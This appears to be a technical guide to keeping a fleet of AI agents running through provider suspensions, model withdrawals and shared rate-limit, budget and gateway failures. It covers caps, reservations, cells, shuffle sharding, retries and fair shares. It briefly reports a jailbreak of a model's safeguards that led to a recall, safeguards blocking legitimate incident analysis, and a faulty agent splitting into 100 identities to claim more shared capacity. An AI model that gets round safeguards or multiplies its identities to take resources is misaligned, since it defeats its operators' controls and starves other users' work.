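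Forty identities under one organisation will still all stop working if the provider suspends that organisation. On Friday 17 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial-technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Belo got an email about a breach of the usage policy, with no details, and could appeal only through an online form. Staff lost their conversation histories and the software integrations they used in their daily work.

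Access returned after about 15 hours. Anthropic apologised briefly and said its detection had been a false positive, according to the news site index.vn. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*, an AI-generated summary, attributes the suspension to automated safeguards. Nobody has reported what triggered them, so the case is not evidence that an agent misbehaved.

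Having separate accounts didn't protect Belo's staff. The reports concern people's accounts rather than agents' API keys, but a fleet of agents under a suspended organisation would have the same problem. Belo may not be the only such case. In an unverified forum post, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme describes the suspension of about 70 users at an agricultural technology company, whose administrators had no warning and were still waiting for a reply a day later.

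Traffic from agents led Google to suspend accounts in February 2026. OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026) describes how Google acted against subscribers who had connected the OpenClaw agent to its models through their personal logins. Google cited malicious usage and worse service for other users. Some subscribers also faced restrictions on Gmail and Workspace, according to Engineer's Codex's *Google Restricts AI Ultra Accounts Over OpenClaw OAuth*. The agents generated the traffic, but their owners had chosen a kind of access that Google didn't allow. A notice in the forum thread *Gemini API Access Disabled (403 ToS) After Using OpenClaw Agent* later announced an automatic unban for all affected accounts. Companies are safer running agents through logins that don't also carry someone's email.

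A provider can also withdraw a model from customers who have done nothing wrong. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said that complying would require disabling both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that officials acted after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed that this justified a recall.

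The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos earlier under a separate approval (Mitchell, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, 2026).

The June withdrawal lasted far longer than Belo's suspension but was easier to work around, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. Belo needed access to a different provider, but a company whose agents used Fable 5 could have switched them to Opus 4.8 with the same account and keys, provided it had tested them on that model.

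### Whether to pay for a second provider

A second account with the same provider is a weak backup. It wouldn't have brought Fable back in June, and a provider that suspends a company may suspend its other accounts too. Providers' terms also commonly forbid banned customers from using another account. A company that wants two accounts, for example to separate two subsidiaries, should get the provider's written agreement before relying on them.

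Switching to employees' personal subscriptions in an emergency could cause another suspension. Engineer's Codex reports that two days before Google's restrictions, Anthropic changed its terms to ban the use of subscription access tokens in third-party tools.

A second provider protects against more, and the model use itself adds little cost. At the same price per token, running the 15 customer-facing agents there would cost the same $648 a working day. The company could keep the backup tested by sending it 2% of these agents' requests all month for about $285, most of which it would have spent at the first provider anyway.

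The engineering work probably costs more. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, and tools may need different formats. Belo's management prepared to move to OpenAI's Codex if the suspension continued, but its technology chief, Pato Molina, said switching between models wasn't straightforward. The company also has to arrange a high enough rate limit in advance, because a new account that allowed 100,000 tokens a minute would support only three of the 15 agents at their normal rate.

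The backup's keys need to be stored separately from the main ones. A company that had saved both in OpenCode's Console might have had to revoke both on the same morning.

Another option is an open-weight model, which a company can download and run on its own machines. No provider can suspend it, but the company has to pay for the hardware and keep it running. After the July intrusion into its systems, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers, and now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

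For the fleet in the example, a second provider is probably worth the money for the 15 customer-facing agents. The five background agents can wait 15 hours, and the 20 coding agents probably can too, because engineers can do the urgent work themselves. A 19-day loss would be harder to manage, but it would give the company time to adapt the coding agents to another model. The company should keep prompts, customer histories and task records for all its agents in its own storage, because a second provider can't supply records that exist only in a suspended account.

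## Deciding which pools to divide

If a company gives each group of agents its own part of a pool, a fault in one group can't use up what the others need. But as with isolated margin, spare capacity can sit idle in one part while agents in another run short. This drawback is much larger for some pools than for others, so the company has to decide separately for each.

### How much capacity separate pools need

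The example so far assumes that every healthy agent uses a steady 30,000 tokens a minute. Real agents' use varies more, since an agent may read a long file one minute and wait for a test to finish the next. Suppose each agent's demand has a mean of 30,000 tokens a minute and a standard deviation (a measure of how far demand usually is from the mean) that is also 30,000.

If *n* agents vary independently, some are quiet while others are busy, so the standard deviation of their total grows only with the square root of *n*. A pool that covers demand up to three standard deviations above the mean needs

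30,000 × (*n* + 3√*n*) tokens a minute

Agents that use the same model, prompt or schedule tend to be busy at the same time. If the correlation between any two agents is *ρ*, the pool needs

30,000 × (*n* + 3√(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))) tokens a minute

| Arrangement | Agents vary independently | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One pool of 40 agents | 1.77 million | 2.89 million |
| Three pools of 15, 20 and 5 | 2.15 million | 3.03 million |
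| Forty pools of one | 4.8 million | 4.8 million |

If the agents' token use is independent, a single pool fits within the limit of 2,000,000 tokens a minute, but dividing it into three takes 22% more capacity, which slightly exceeds the limit. At a correlation of 0.2, even a single pool needs more than the limit. Dividing it then adds only 5%, because agents that are busy at the same time leave little unused capacity to share.

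Even at a correlation of 0.025, the single pool needs the full 2,000,000. If each agent has its own key, the company can estimate the correlation from its usage records. It divides the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the fleet's total demand per minute by the sum of the 40 agents' own variances. The ratio is about 1 if the agents are independent. If the agents vary by similar amounts, the correlation is roughly the ratio minus 1, divided by 39, so a ratio of 8.8 means a correlation of 0.2.

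A margin of three standard deviations protects a single agent less well than a large group. Demand can't fall below zero, so an agent whose mean and standard deviation are equal must have occasional large peaks. If its demand followed an exponential distribution, a common pattern of this kind, it would exceed its own limit of 120,000 tokens in about 1.8% of minutes, or 190 minutes a month. Forty independent agents sharing one pool would exceed their limit of 1.77 million in about 0.4% of minutes, or 40 minutes a month. Forty separate pools would need nearly three times the capacity, and each agent would still run short more often than in the shared pool.

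Budgets need much less spare room when divided, because busy and quiet minutes average out over a month. If each minute were independent of the last, three standard deviations of an agent's monthly spending would be only about $28, compared with its normal $950. Real agents have busy days and weeks, so they need a wider margin, but the $60,000 budget is enough to give each of them $1,500.

### Caps and reservations

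A cap is the most a group may use, and a reservation is an amount that others can't take from it. The limits a customer can set on its Anthropic workspaces are caps. Anthropic describes all its limits as maximum usage, "not guaranteed minimums". In its example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute limits one workspace to 30,000. The other workspaces can then always use 10,000, plus whatever the first leaves unused. The cap doesn't protect the limited workspace, since the others could still use all 40,000 before it gets any.

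The company therefore has to cap the coding and background agents to protect its customer-facing agents. If the organisation's limit is *L* and the caps on all the other groups add up to *K*, a group without a cap is guaranteed at least *L* − *K*.

Suppose the company caps the background workspace at 400,000 tokens a minute. When the fault starts, the background agents get 400,000 and the other 35 agents use their normal 1,050,000, for a total of 1.45 million. Agents outside the background group are unaffected. But the five background agents request 1,120,000 between them, so about 64% of their demand fails. Without the cap, the four healthy ones would have lost only 8%.

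Smaller groups reduce this harm. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces by default, so the company could give each agent its own workspace, capped at 120,000. The caps add up to 4.8 million, so they don't guarantee any agent a share. But one faulty agent could use at most 120,000, and the fleet's total would then be 1.29 million.

| Arrangement | Faulty agent receives | Refusals for the four other background agents | Refusals for the other 35 |
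|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 922,000 | 8% | 8% |
| Background group capped at 400,000 | 357,000 | 64% | None |
| Every agent capped at 120,000 | 120,000 | None | None |

The table assumes that healthy agents stay at their steady 30,000. The fleet would exceed 2,000,000 only if at least nine agents reached their caps at the same time, so individual caps work well against one faulty agent but poorly against a bad prompt that every agent receives. Separate workspaces also keep files separate, which is a problem for agents that need to read each other's files.

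Only caps that fit within the limit give a firm guarantee. If the company capped the coding agents at 800,000 and the background agents at 400,000, the customer-facing agents could count on 800,000, almost exactly what the three-standard-deviation rule gives for 15 independent agents. But the coding agents need about 1,000,000 by the same rule, and they would hit their cap in about 7% of minutes even when the customer-facing agents were idle.

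Capping input tokens alone isn't enough, because Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens separately. On its Start tier, Claude Opus 5 has a limit of 2,000,000 input tokens a minute but only 1,000 requests. A looping agent that sent 1,000 requests of 300 tokens each in a minute would use 300,000 tokens, well within the background group's cap, but could still block the whole fleet. The company therefore also needs to cap requests and output tokens for each model the agents use.

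The ramp limit can also cause requests to fail. With the step of 200,000 assumed earlier, the limit is 1.4 million when the fault begins, slightly below the 1.45 million that the background cap allows, so a few requests across the fleet would fail in the first minute. A background cap of 350,000 would prevent this and still cover the normal peaks of five independent agents.

A spending limit on an organisation's default workspace may not count or stop some usage, including sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents. Agents that need a firm limit should therefore run in a workspace the organisation has created.

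### Reservations

AWS Lambda, a service that runs short programs on request, offers a true reservation. A company might use Lambda for the tools its agents call, such as a program that issues refunds. Lambda limits concurrency, the number of requests in progress at once, across the whole account. According to AWS's *Configuring reserved concurrency for an Event Function*, if the limit is 1,000 and the company reserves 100 for the refund program, all its other programs share the remaining 900, even when the refund program is idle. The reservation is also a cap, so the refund program can't go above 100. AWS doesn't charge for the reservation, but at least 100 units of the account's concurrency must stay unreserved.

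The amount to reserve is roughly requests per second times the seconds each one takes. A refund program that receives five requests a second and takes two seconds to handle each has about ten in progress on average. AWS suggests reserving at least the usual peak for a program that must not drop requests.

Microsoft's Azure cloud service divides model capacity in a similar way. A customer has a quota of tokens per minute for each model, region and deployment type, and assigns it to one or more deployments. According to Microsoft, a customer with 240,000 tokens per minute could create one deployment with all of it or two with 120,000 each. One deployment can't use tokens assigned to another. A company with 2,000,000 tokens per minute could therefore reserve a deployment of 800,000 for its customer-facing agents, as long as its background agents don't have credentials for that deployment. Moving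 quota between deployments can take up to 15 minutes to work, which is too slow for a sudden rush of customers.

This protects agents from each other but not from Microsoft's other customers. Ordinary deployments share computing capacity with many customers, and Microsoft may lower a deployment's limit when demand is high, typically for a few hours. Customers who need firm capacity have to buy it.

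Several providers sell such capacity, or used to:

- OpenAI offers enterprise customers capacity that comes on top of their rate limits and stays available at peak times, according to OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*.
- Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS sells access to models from several companies, launched reservations of one or three months for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Demand above the reserved amount moves to the ordinary pay-as-you-go service, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) explains.
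- Anthropic's equivalent, Priority Tier, is open only to organisations that already have a commitment, according to Anthropic's *Service tiers*.

Buying capacity from a provider doesn't divide it among the buyer's own agents, so if all 40 can use it, the faulty one can exhaust it. At Anthropic, requests use Priority Tier by default. A company that still has a Priority Tier commitment should set `service_tier` to `standard_only` for its coding and background agents to leave the priority capacity for the customer-facing ones.

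A reservation wastes less if its owner can lend out the idle part. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, does this for requests to its central server. Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness* describes how administrators sort requests into priority levels, each with a normal share of the server's capacity for simultaneous requests and limits on how much it may lend and borrow. The software adjusts the shares periodically, and a level gets back what it lent when its demand returns.

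A company could apply the same rule to tokens in its own gateway. If the customer-facing agents and the coding agents each had a share of 800,000, and the customer-facing agents could lend up to 40% of theirs, they would always keep at least 480,000. The coding agents could then reach 1,120,000 at quiet times, enough for their normal peaks. However, 480,000 is barely above the customer-facing agents' average demand, so a sudden rush of customers would have to wait for the next adjustment. More frequent adjustments or a smaller loan would shorten the wait.

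### Bulkheads and cells

Bulkheads are the walls that divide a ship's hull into watertight compartments, so that a leak floods only one. Engineers use the word for any boundary that stops a failure from spreading through a system. A cell isolates more than a cap or a separate queue does, because it is a complete copy of the system that shares nothing with the other copies and handles part of the work. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* gives the example of a system with ten cells, where the failure of one leaves 90% of requests unaffected. A router sends each request to a cell based on a label, such as the customer's ID.

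Dividing a system into cells can also make failures more frequent, because each cell can fail separately. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* acknowledges that a system with *n* cells should have *n* times as many failures, each with 1/*n* of the impact. By that reasoning, division avoids total outages but leaves the average harm unchanged. AWS still expects a net gain, because engineers can test a small cell to its breaking point and repair it faster, but it gives no measurements to support this.

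The case for cells is stronger when an agent causes the failure. Dividing a pool doesn't change how many agents the company runs, so it doesn't change how many develop faults. If one agent in 40 develops a fault each month, it can stop all 40 when they share a pool but only ten when they work in four equal cells. AWS's "*n* times as many" failures applies to pools that break down by themselves, such as a gateway that crashes.

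A group of agents needs much more than its own workspace to be a cell. In the inventory, a customer-facing agent and a coding agent share six pools, including the gateway and the payment card. Separate workspaces with their own keys and caps would divide some of these pools, but an expired card or a stopped gateway would still halt both. To put the agents in separate cells, the company would need separate provider organisations with separate payment methods.

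Cells also have to stay separate once built. AWS's *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* warns against letting cells grow without limit and against updating all of them at once. For agents, an update may be a new prompt or model version. Suppose a new prompt makes every agent read 70% more text. If the company gives it to all 40 agents together, demand rises to 2.04 million tokens a minute, which is over the limit. If it starts with the five background agents, demand rises by only 105,000 tokens a minute, and the company can see the problem in its usage figures before it affects the other agents.

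The router can't be divided in the same way, because every request has to pass through it. AWS therefore recommends keeping it as simple as possible. A gateway that holds keys, counts spending and queues requests does far more than a router should, so each cell needs its own gateway.

### Shuffle sharding

Ordinary division puts each agent in one group, and a faulty agent can stop every other agent in its group. Shuffle sharding gives each agent a different combination of resources, so two agents may share one resource but seldom share them all. Amazon developed it to protect Route 53, its service for looking up internet addresses, from attacks aimed at single customers.

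Suppose the company has eight independent model accounts, each with a limit of 250,000 tokens a minute. It assigns every agent a random pair and programs it to switch to the other account when one refuses it. Eight accounts form 28 different pairs. (An older AWS post, *Shuffle Sharding*, gives 56, which counts each pair twice.) If one agent exhausts both of its accounts, the 39 others fall on average into these groups:

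| Accounts shared with the faulty agent | Average number of agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.4 | They stop |
| One | 16.7 | They switch to their other account |
| None | 20.9 | They continue normally |

If the company had divided the same accounts into four fixed pairs with ten agents on each, nine healthy agents would stop. If it deliberately spread the 40 agents evenly over the 28 possible pairs, no agent would share both accounts with more than one other, and the average would fall from 1.4 others to 0.6. Ten accounts would give 45 pairs, enough for each agent to have its own.

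The remaining accounts need enough spare capacity for the agents that switch to them. The six remaining accounts would each carry an average of about 188,000 tokens a minute, up from 150,000, which leaves a reasonable margin below the 250,000 limit. If the accounts normally ran at 90% of their limits, the agents that switched would have overloaded them too.

Route 53 works on a much larger scale. According to AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, it has 2,048 virtual name servers and assigns four to each customer's domain, which allows about 730 billion combinations. AWS can ensure that no two domains share more than two servers. A fleet of 40 agents with eight accounts gets much weaker protection of the same kind.

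Shuffle sharding also weakens quickly if several agents fail together. With two faulty agents, a healthy one has a 16% chance of losing both of its accounts, and with four the chance is 45%. Kubernetes uses shuffle sharding to assign requests to queues and publishes similar figures. If each source of requests gets 12 of 32 queues, the chance that one heavy user completely blocks a light user is about 4 in a billion. With four heavy users it is 11%, and with 16 it is 99%. Shuffle sharding is therefore a poor defence against a bad update that affects the whole fleet.

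Shuffle sharding works only if the eight accounts are independent. Eight keys or eight workspaces under one Anthropic organisation all draw on the organisation's limit, so the faulty agent would exhaust every pair at once. Switching could make things worse, because each refused agent would immediately retry through another key for the same pool. Opening eight separate organisations might solve this, if the provider allows it.

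Separate AWS accounts are a better foundation because AWS sets quotas per account, according to its guide to using multiple accounts. Shuffle sharding is probably easiest in the company's own infrastructure, where it can run eight small gateways or eight queues without asking anyone, although this won't help if they all forward to the same exhausted account.

### AWS's advice to isolate and to share

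AWS's guide to building systems of agents recommends both separating resources and consolidating them. On reliability, *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* recommends grouping agents by priority and running each group on its own infrastructure. It warns against treating all agents as equally important and rates the risk of ignoring this advice as high. It also notes that agents in one account still share the account's model capacity, so separate infrastructure isn't enough.

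AWS's sustainability guidance *AGENTSUS01-BP03 Optimize resource utilization through shared services* recommends moving connection pools, caches, queues and authentication into services that all agents use. Otherwise the company pays for the same equipment separately for each agent. AWS rates the risk of not following this recommendation as medium.

A company that followed both without comparing them could put its customer-facing agents on dedicated machines and then connect every agent to one queue. A background agent that filled the queue would still delay the customer-facing agents. Central authentication, which AWS calls the simplest shared service to set up, would also stop the whole fleet if it were down for longer than the agents' access tokens last.

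The company can follow both recommendations if it shares the design of a service but runs a separate copy for each priority group. The 40 agents would then need only three queues. Engineers would still maintain one program, and a flood of background work would fill only the background queue.

Caches need more care, because sharing one makes it more useful. Once one agent fetches a document, the others can read the stored copy. But if the cache fails, every agent goes back to the original source at once and may overload it. A shared cache is fine if the source can handle that load. Otherwise, the company should either divide the cache or limit how fast the agents can send requests to the source.

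### A rule for each pool

Dividing a pool is worthwhile if

*N* × (*H*<sub>shared</sub> − *H*<sub>divided</sub>) > *C*

where *N* is the expected number of failures a year, *H* is the harm from one failure under each arrangement, and *C* is the yearly cost of division. The harm depends on which agents stop and how long recovery takes. (If dividing the pool also makes it fail more often, the company should compare the total yearly harm instead.)

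If background agents overload the gateway four times a year, for example, for half an hour each time, and 15 customer-facing agents each handle six customers an hour, the company fails to answer 180 customers a year. A separate gateway for the customer-facing agents at $100 a month is then worth having if each unanswered customer costs the company more than about $6.67.

Companies seldom have good figures for *N*, but many decisions don't depend on it. A company should divide a pool if doing so takes almost no money or effort, if a failure would do permanent harm, or if only an outsider could restore access. A pool that refills within seconds can usually stay shared, with caps on the agents most likely to misuse it.

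| Pool | Harm if lost | Recovery | Cost of division | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | All 40 agents stop; a thief may read files | Minutes to hours | Almost none | One key per agent |
| Monthly budget | All 40 stop | Up to weeks, unless someone raises it | Some money left unspent | Divide by group, with a cap on each agent |
| Email reputation | 15 customer-facing agents can't send email | Until AWS completes a review | A second sending account | Separate customer email from reminders |
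| GitHub user account | 20 coding agents stop | An hour; unknown after a ban | More identities to manage | Divide where GitHub's terms allow it |
| Gateway | All 40 stop | Minutes | An extra copy to run | Separate the customer-facing agents first |
| Model rate limit | Some requests fail | Seconds | 22% more capacity for three pools of independent agents | Keep shared, with caps |
| Ramp limit | Some requests fail | Minutes | A second organisation | Keep shared |
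| Web search | 25 agents work without search | Probably seconds | A second organisation or search provider | Keep shared |
| File storage | 20 agents can't save files | Until someone deletes files | A second organisation or storage service | Keep the quota shared but separate the files |
| Payment card | All 40 stop | Until a payment succeeds | A second card | Use a different card for the backup provider |

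The decision on the model rate limit changes if the provider will raise the limit for free. Anthropic's Scale tier allows 10,000,000 tokens a minute for most models, more than twice the 4.8 million that 40 separate pools need. The company could then cap every agent at 250,000, and each could use its full amount even if the other 39 were at their caps.

A higher rate limit would let the fleet exhaust its budget faster, though. At 10,000,000 tokens a minute, the fleet could spend $30 a minute instead of $6 and use up the entire $60,000 in about 33 hours. The company should therefore divide its budget before asking for the higher limit.

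## Rationing the pools that stay shared

The company in the example keeps several pools shared, including the model's rate limit and web search. Caps stop one agent from using up a whole pool, but they don't determine which agent's request goes first when the pool runs short. The company's gateway can set that order, because every request passes through it and it can record which agent sent each one.

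*HiveMind* describes an open-source gateway built for this purpose and gives its formulas and default settings. Agents need no changes to use it. They send their requests to a local address, and the gateway forwards them to the model provider.

### What a gateway does with each request

Admission control comes first and limits how many requests can be in progress at once. When the maximum is reached, the gateway makes new requests wait. HiveMind's default maximum is 5 for Anthropic and 10 for OpenAI. Five is probably too few for 40 agents. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar (2026), in *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits*, timed Claude Opus 5.5 at 117 tokens a second after a delay of 0.46 seconds, so a 1,000-token answer takes about nine seconds. If each agent needed one such answer a minute, six requests would need to be in progress on average, and a gateway that allowed only five couldn't keep up.

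The queue of waiting requests needs a maximum too. If agents give up after 60 seconds, the gateway should refuse new requests before the queue reaches 2,000,000 tokens, the point at which duplicates begin. Each scarce resource needs its own maximum. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a single maximum for the whole fleet either leaves some resources idle or overloads the scarcest one. Microsoft's *Design throttling to improve resilience* adds that throttling only at the gateway can move an overload elsewhere. For example, if the gateway released delayed answers to 20 coding agents at once, all 20 agents might contact GitHub in the same minute.

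To track rate limits, HiveMind reads the provider's response headers and pauses the agents when less than 10% of the limit and at most two requests remain. It also keeps its own count of requests and tokens over the past minute, which works before the first response arrives. For Anthropic, the default limits for this count are 50 requests and 80,000 tokens. A company entitled to 2,000,000 tokens a minute could hold its fleet to 4% of that if it forgot to change the defaults. Anthropic recommends that gateways read the current limits from its Rate Limits API at startup and on a schedule.

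Counting over the past minute is stricter than a token bucket. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar prove that if an account never requests more than *L* tokens in any 60 seconds, a bucket that holds *L*, starts full and refills at *L* a minute will never refuse it. At most *T*/60 + 1 one-minute windows are needed to cover the *T* seconds since the bucket was last full, so demand over that time can't exceed *L* + *LT*/60, which is what the bucket has had available. But a full bucket of 2,000,000 tokens can supply nearly 4,000,000 in a minute, half from storage and half from the refill, so the gateway might hold back half of a burst that the provider would have accepted, though steady demand isn't affected.

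The third control, adaptive concurrency, adjusts the maximum number of requests in progress. HiveMind's rule for the current maximum *c* is

*c*<sub>new</sub> = min(*C*<sub>max</sub>, *c* + 0.5) if the average response time is within a target

*c*<sub>new</sub> = max(*C*<sub>min</sub>, *c*/2) if it is above the target, or after an error

TCP, the protocol that stops internet connections from flooding a network, uses the same idea. If the maximum is 16 and a request fails, the maximum drops to 8 and takes 16 good intervals to recover. The slow rise keeps the fleet from hitting the limit again right away.

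HiveMind's default target response time for Anthropic is three seconds. At the speed measured for Opus 5.5, any answer longer than about 300 tokens takes longer. If HiveMind times whole answers, it would keep halving the maximum even when nothing was wrong, so the company should base the target on its own normal response times.

If errors continue, a circuit breaker stops traffic altogether. HiveMind's breaker opens when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed. The gateway answers every request with a 503 error for ten seconds, then lets one test request through. If that request succeeds, normal service resumes; otherwise, the breaker opens again.

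One breaker for the whole fleet can spread a fault that a cap had contained. Suppose the faulty agent has its own workspace, capped at 120,000 tokens a minute, and all requests are the same size. The provider refuses 88% of that agent's requests, and these refusals make up about 41% of all requests from the fleet. Any 20 requests in a row then have roughly a one in four chance of including at least ten failures. The breaker would soon open and block 39 healthy agents, so each workspace needs its own breaker.

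While a breaker is open, the gateway can send requests to a backup provider, but it has to send the whole conversation. The backup correctly recalled an earlier fact in 744 of 750 conversations when Pandey and Singh forwarded the full history, and in none when they forwarded only the latest message.

A priority queue sets the order in which waiting tasks run. HiveMind has four priority levels, and within each level it first runs the task with the lowest estimated token use. Suppose the company puts customer-facing agents first, coding agents second and background agents last. During the fault, the first two groups together get the full 1,050,000 tokens a minute they need. The background agents share the remaining 950,000, about 15% less than they need.

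This order works badly if the faulty agent is in the top group. If a customer-facing agent jumped to 1,000,000 tokens a minute, its group would take 1,420,000. The coding agents would lose about 3% of their demand, and the background agents would get nothing until the fault ended.

A queue can also make an ordinary shortage less disruptive. Suppose all 40 agents are healthy but unusually busy, and together request 2,170,000 tokens a minute. Random refusals would interrupt about 80% of tasks that take 20 calls. If the gateway paused four agents instead, demand would fall below the limit and the other 36 could work normally. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* describes this technique, in which the service returns errors to a consistent subset of clients so that the rest still get good service.

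Software can plan the order of work that the company knows about in advance. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar's scheduler chooses a model and a start time for every task in a workflow. In simulations with 15 to 40 initial tasks, it finished 45% sooner than a strong rule that chose tasks as they became ready, and cost 11% less. It finished about 25 seconds sooner still when it kept its original plan instead of revising it during the run. This kind of planning suits coding jobs better than customers' messages, which arrive without notice.

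The gateway also charges each agent's tokens to a budget. HiveMind warns an agent at 85% of its budget, and at 100% it saves the agent's state and stops it. A monthly budget of $1,500 would stop the faulty agent only after 500 minutes, and the other agents would be short of tokens until then. A daily budget of $100 would stop it after 33 minutes and still leave ample room for a healthy agent, which spends about $43 a working day. The gateway can also tighten a limit immediately, whereas a change to an Anthropic workspace limit may not take effect for about an hour. In that hour the faulty agent could read 60 million tokens, at a cost of $180.

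### Retries with a budget

The last control deals with failures. If the provider returns a 429 or a temporary server error, or the connection drops, HiveMind resends the request itself, and the agent sees only a slower answer. The delay before retry *k* is

*d<sub>k</sub>* = min(*d*<sub>max</sub>, *d*<sub>base</sub> × 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *u*)

where *u* is a random amount between zero and *d*<sub>base</sub>. A `retry-after` header from the provider overrides this delay. Requests that fail together may all carry the same header value, so the gateway should add a random amount in that case too.

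*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that retries need "a budget, not just a count", because they raise demand just as capacity falls. HiveMind's retry rule sets no such budget for the fleet as a whole. A common limit caps retries at 10% of all requests sent, which keeps total load to at most 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11, times the original demand, however many requests fail.

The retry budget raises the fleet's safe level from 1,000,000 tokens a minute, with one retry per request, to 1,800,000, according to the formula that Huang and colleagues derived for metastable failures. Normal demand is 1,200,000, so the budget makes a vulnerable fleet safe, provided the agents don't add retries of their own. It would hardly interfere in a mild shortage. At a 7.8% refusal rate, retries would make up about 7.8% of requests, which is within the budget.

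Resending a request is riskier for tools than for models. If a connection drops just after the payment service has issued a refund, resending the request may issue a second refund. Under *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, clients should reuse an idempotency key when they retry. This label lets the service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice.

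### How well HiveMind works

HiveMind's developers built it after an incident on 15 April 2026, when they ran 11 Claude Code agents at once to write scripts demonstrating security flaws. All 11 shared one Anthropic key and one network proxy. Three failed before finishing, two because their connections dropped and one after a 502 error, which usually means that a server relaying the request got no valid response from the next server. Each had used about 45,000 tokens. The developers say that all 11 would have succeeded if started five seconds apart, but they don't report trying it.

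None of the three deaths involved a 429 error, so the pool that failed may have been the shared network proxy rather than the provider's rate limit.

The developers then tested HiveMind with simulated agents and a simulated model provider in seven scenarios:

| Scenario | Agents | Requests allowed a minute | Random errors | Died without HiveMind | Died with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fleet | 5 | 50 | None | 0% | 0% |
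| Medium fleet | 10 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| Large fleet | 20 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| Very large fleet | 50 | 50 | None | 100% | 0% |
| Replay of the incident | 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| Strict limit and many errors | 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| Sudden slow responses | 10 | 60 | None | 100% | 0% |

The apparently enormous improvement is relative to agents that had no retries without HiveMind and stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from. Ten such agents exceed a limit of 50 requests a minute once they average more than five calls each, and every refusal then stops one of them. Real agents usually tolerate more errors. Joshi's harness, for example, makes up to 18 attempts.

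The developers also replayed the incident with some controls turned off:

| Controls in use | Agents that died, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| All except admission control | 0 |
| All except rate tracking | 0 |
| All except adaptive concurrency and circuit breaker | 1 |
| All except retry | 7 |
| Admission control only | 9 |

Retry accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Seven agents died when HiveMind had every control except retry, compared with eight with no gateway. The developers report that this test disproved their expectation that admission control alone would be enough. Differences of one or two agents probably mean little, because the full system lost two agents in the main test of this scenario and none in this one.

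Tests on real software showed only that the HiveMind gateway adds little delay, less than 3 milliseconds per request. Ten agents made three calls each to two model servers running on local machines. Local servers queue requests instead of refusing them, so the agents never had to compete, and all ten finished with or without HiveMind.

### Whether retries have to be central

The developers argue that letting each agent retry separately wouldn't work, because the agents would all retry at the same moment. They report no test of this, and other experiments suggest that separate retries can work if the delays are random.

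In *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting*, Farkiani, Liu and Crowley (2025) had up to 100 clients share one quota without a gateway to coordinate them. The clients sent up to 800 requests in about five minutes, and the quota allowed 500. With exponential backoff and random delays, every request eventually succeeded, though the clients received many HTTP 429 (rate-limit) errors.

Each client then got its own token bucket, which raised its sending rate by about 20% after a success and halved it after a refusal (an HTTP 429). With 100 clients and 800 requests, this cut refusals by about 90% and made the run 23% longer. In another version, clients also reported their refusals to a central server, which told them how busy the others were. That cut refusals by 92% and made the run only 12% longer. The clients weren't AI agents, and every request counted the same against the limit, so the exact figures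 may not carry over.

Pandey and Singh also reported success with separate, randomised retries. Their evidence is weaker than it appears because their final run of 750 conversations used Anthropic as the backup instead of the Google model involved in the original failure.

Farkiani and colleagues fairly criticize central gateways for moving the bottleneck to the gateway, which then needs protection itself. But their own method relies on every client to slow itself down, and a faulty agent may not do so. The main reason to have a gateway is probably to restrain such an agent, since well-behaved agents could manage their retries without one.

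### Fair shares, and one agent that becomes 100

Agents with the same priority need a rule for dividing the available tokens. Under max-min fairness, an agent *i* that asks for *d<sub>i</sub>* tokens receives min(*d<sub>i</sub>*, *s*), the smaller of its request and a common ceiling *s*. The gateway sets *s* so that the allocations add up to the limit.

In the example, an equal share of 2,000,000 tokens a minute is 50,000 for each of the 40 agents. The 39 healthy agents need only 30,000 each, which leaves 780,000 unused. The faulty agent gets those plus its own 50,000, for a total of 830,000. No healthy agent loses a request, and all the capacity is used. The faulty agent still spends about $2.49 a minute, so it also needs a budget.

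Now suppose the faulty agent passes its work to 100 helper agents, each with its own identity and each asking for 10,000 tokens a minute. An equal share among 139 identities is about 14,400, so all 100 helpers get everything they ask for. The 39 healthy agents divide the remaining 1,000,000 and get about 25,600 each. That is worse for them than having no fairness rule at all:

| Rule | Each healthy agent | Faulty agent and its helpers |
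|---|---|---|
| Refusals in proportion to demand | 27,650 | 922,000 |
| Max-min fairness, one identity | 30,000 | 830,000 |
| Max-min fairness, 100 identities | 25,600 | 1,000,000 |
| Max-min fairness by owner, 100 identities | 30,000 | 830,000 |

Traders can exploit some exchanges' auto-deleveraging rules by splitting their accounts in the same way. Many agents start helpers as a normal part of their work, so an agent can split itself without trying to cheat.

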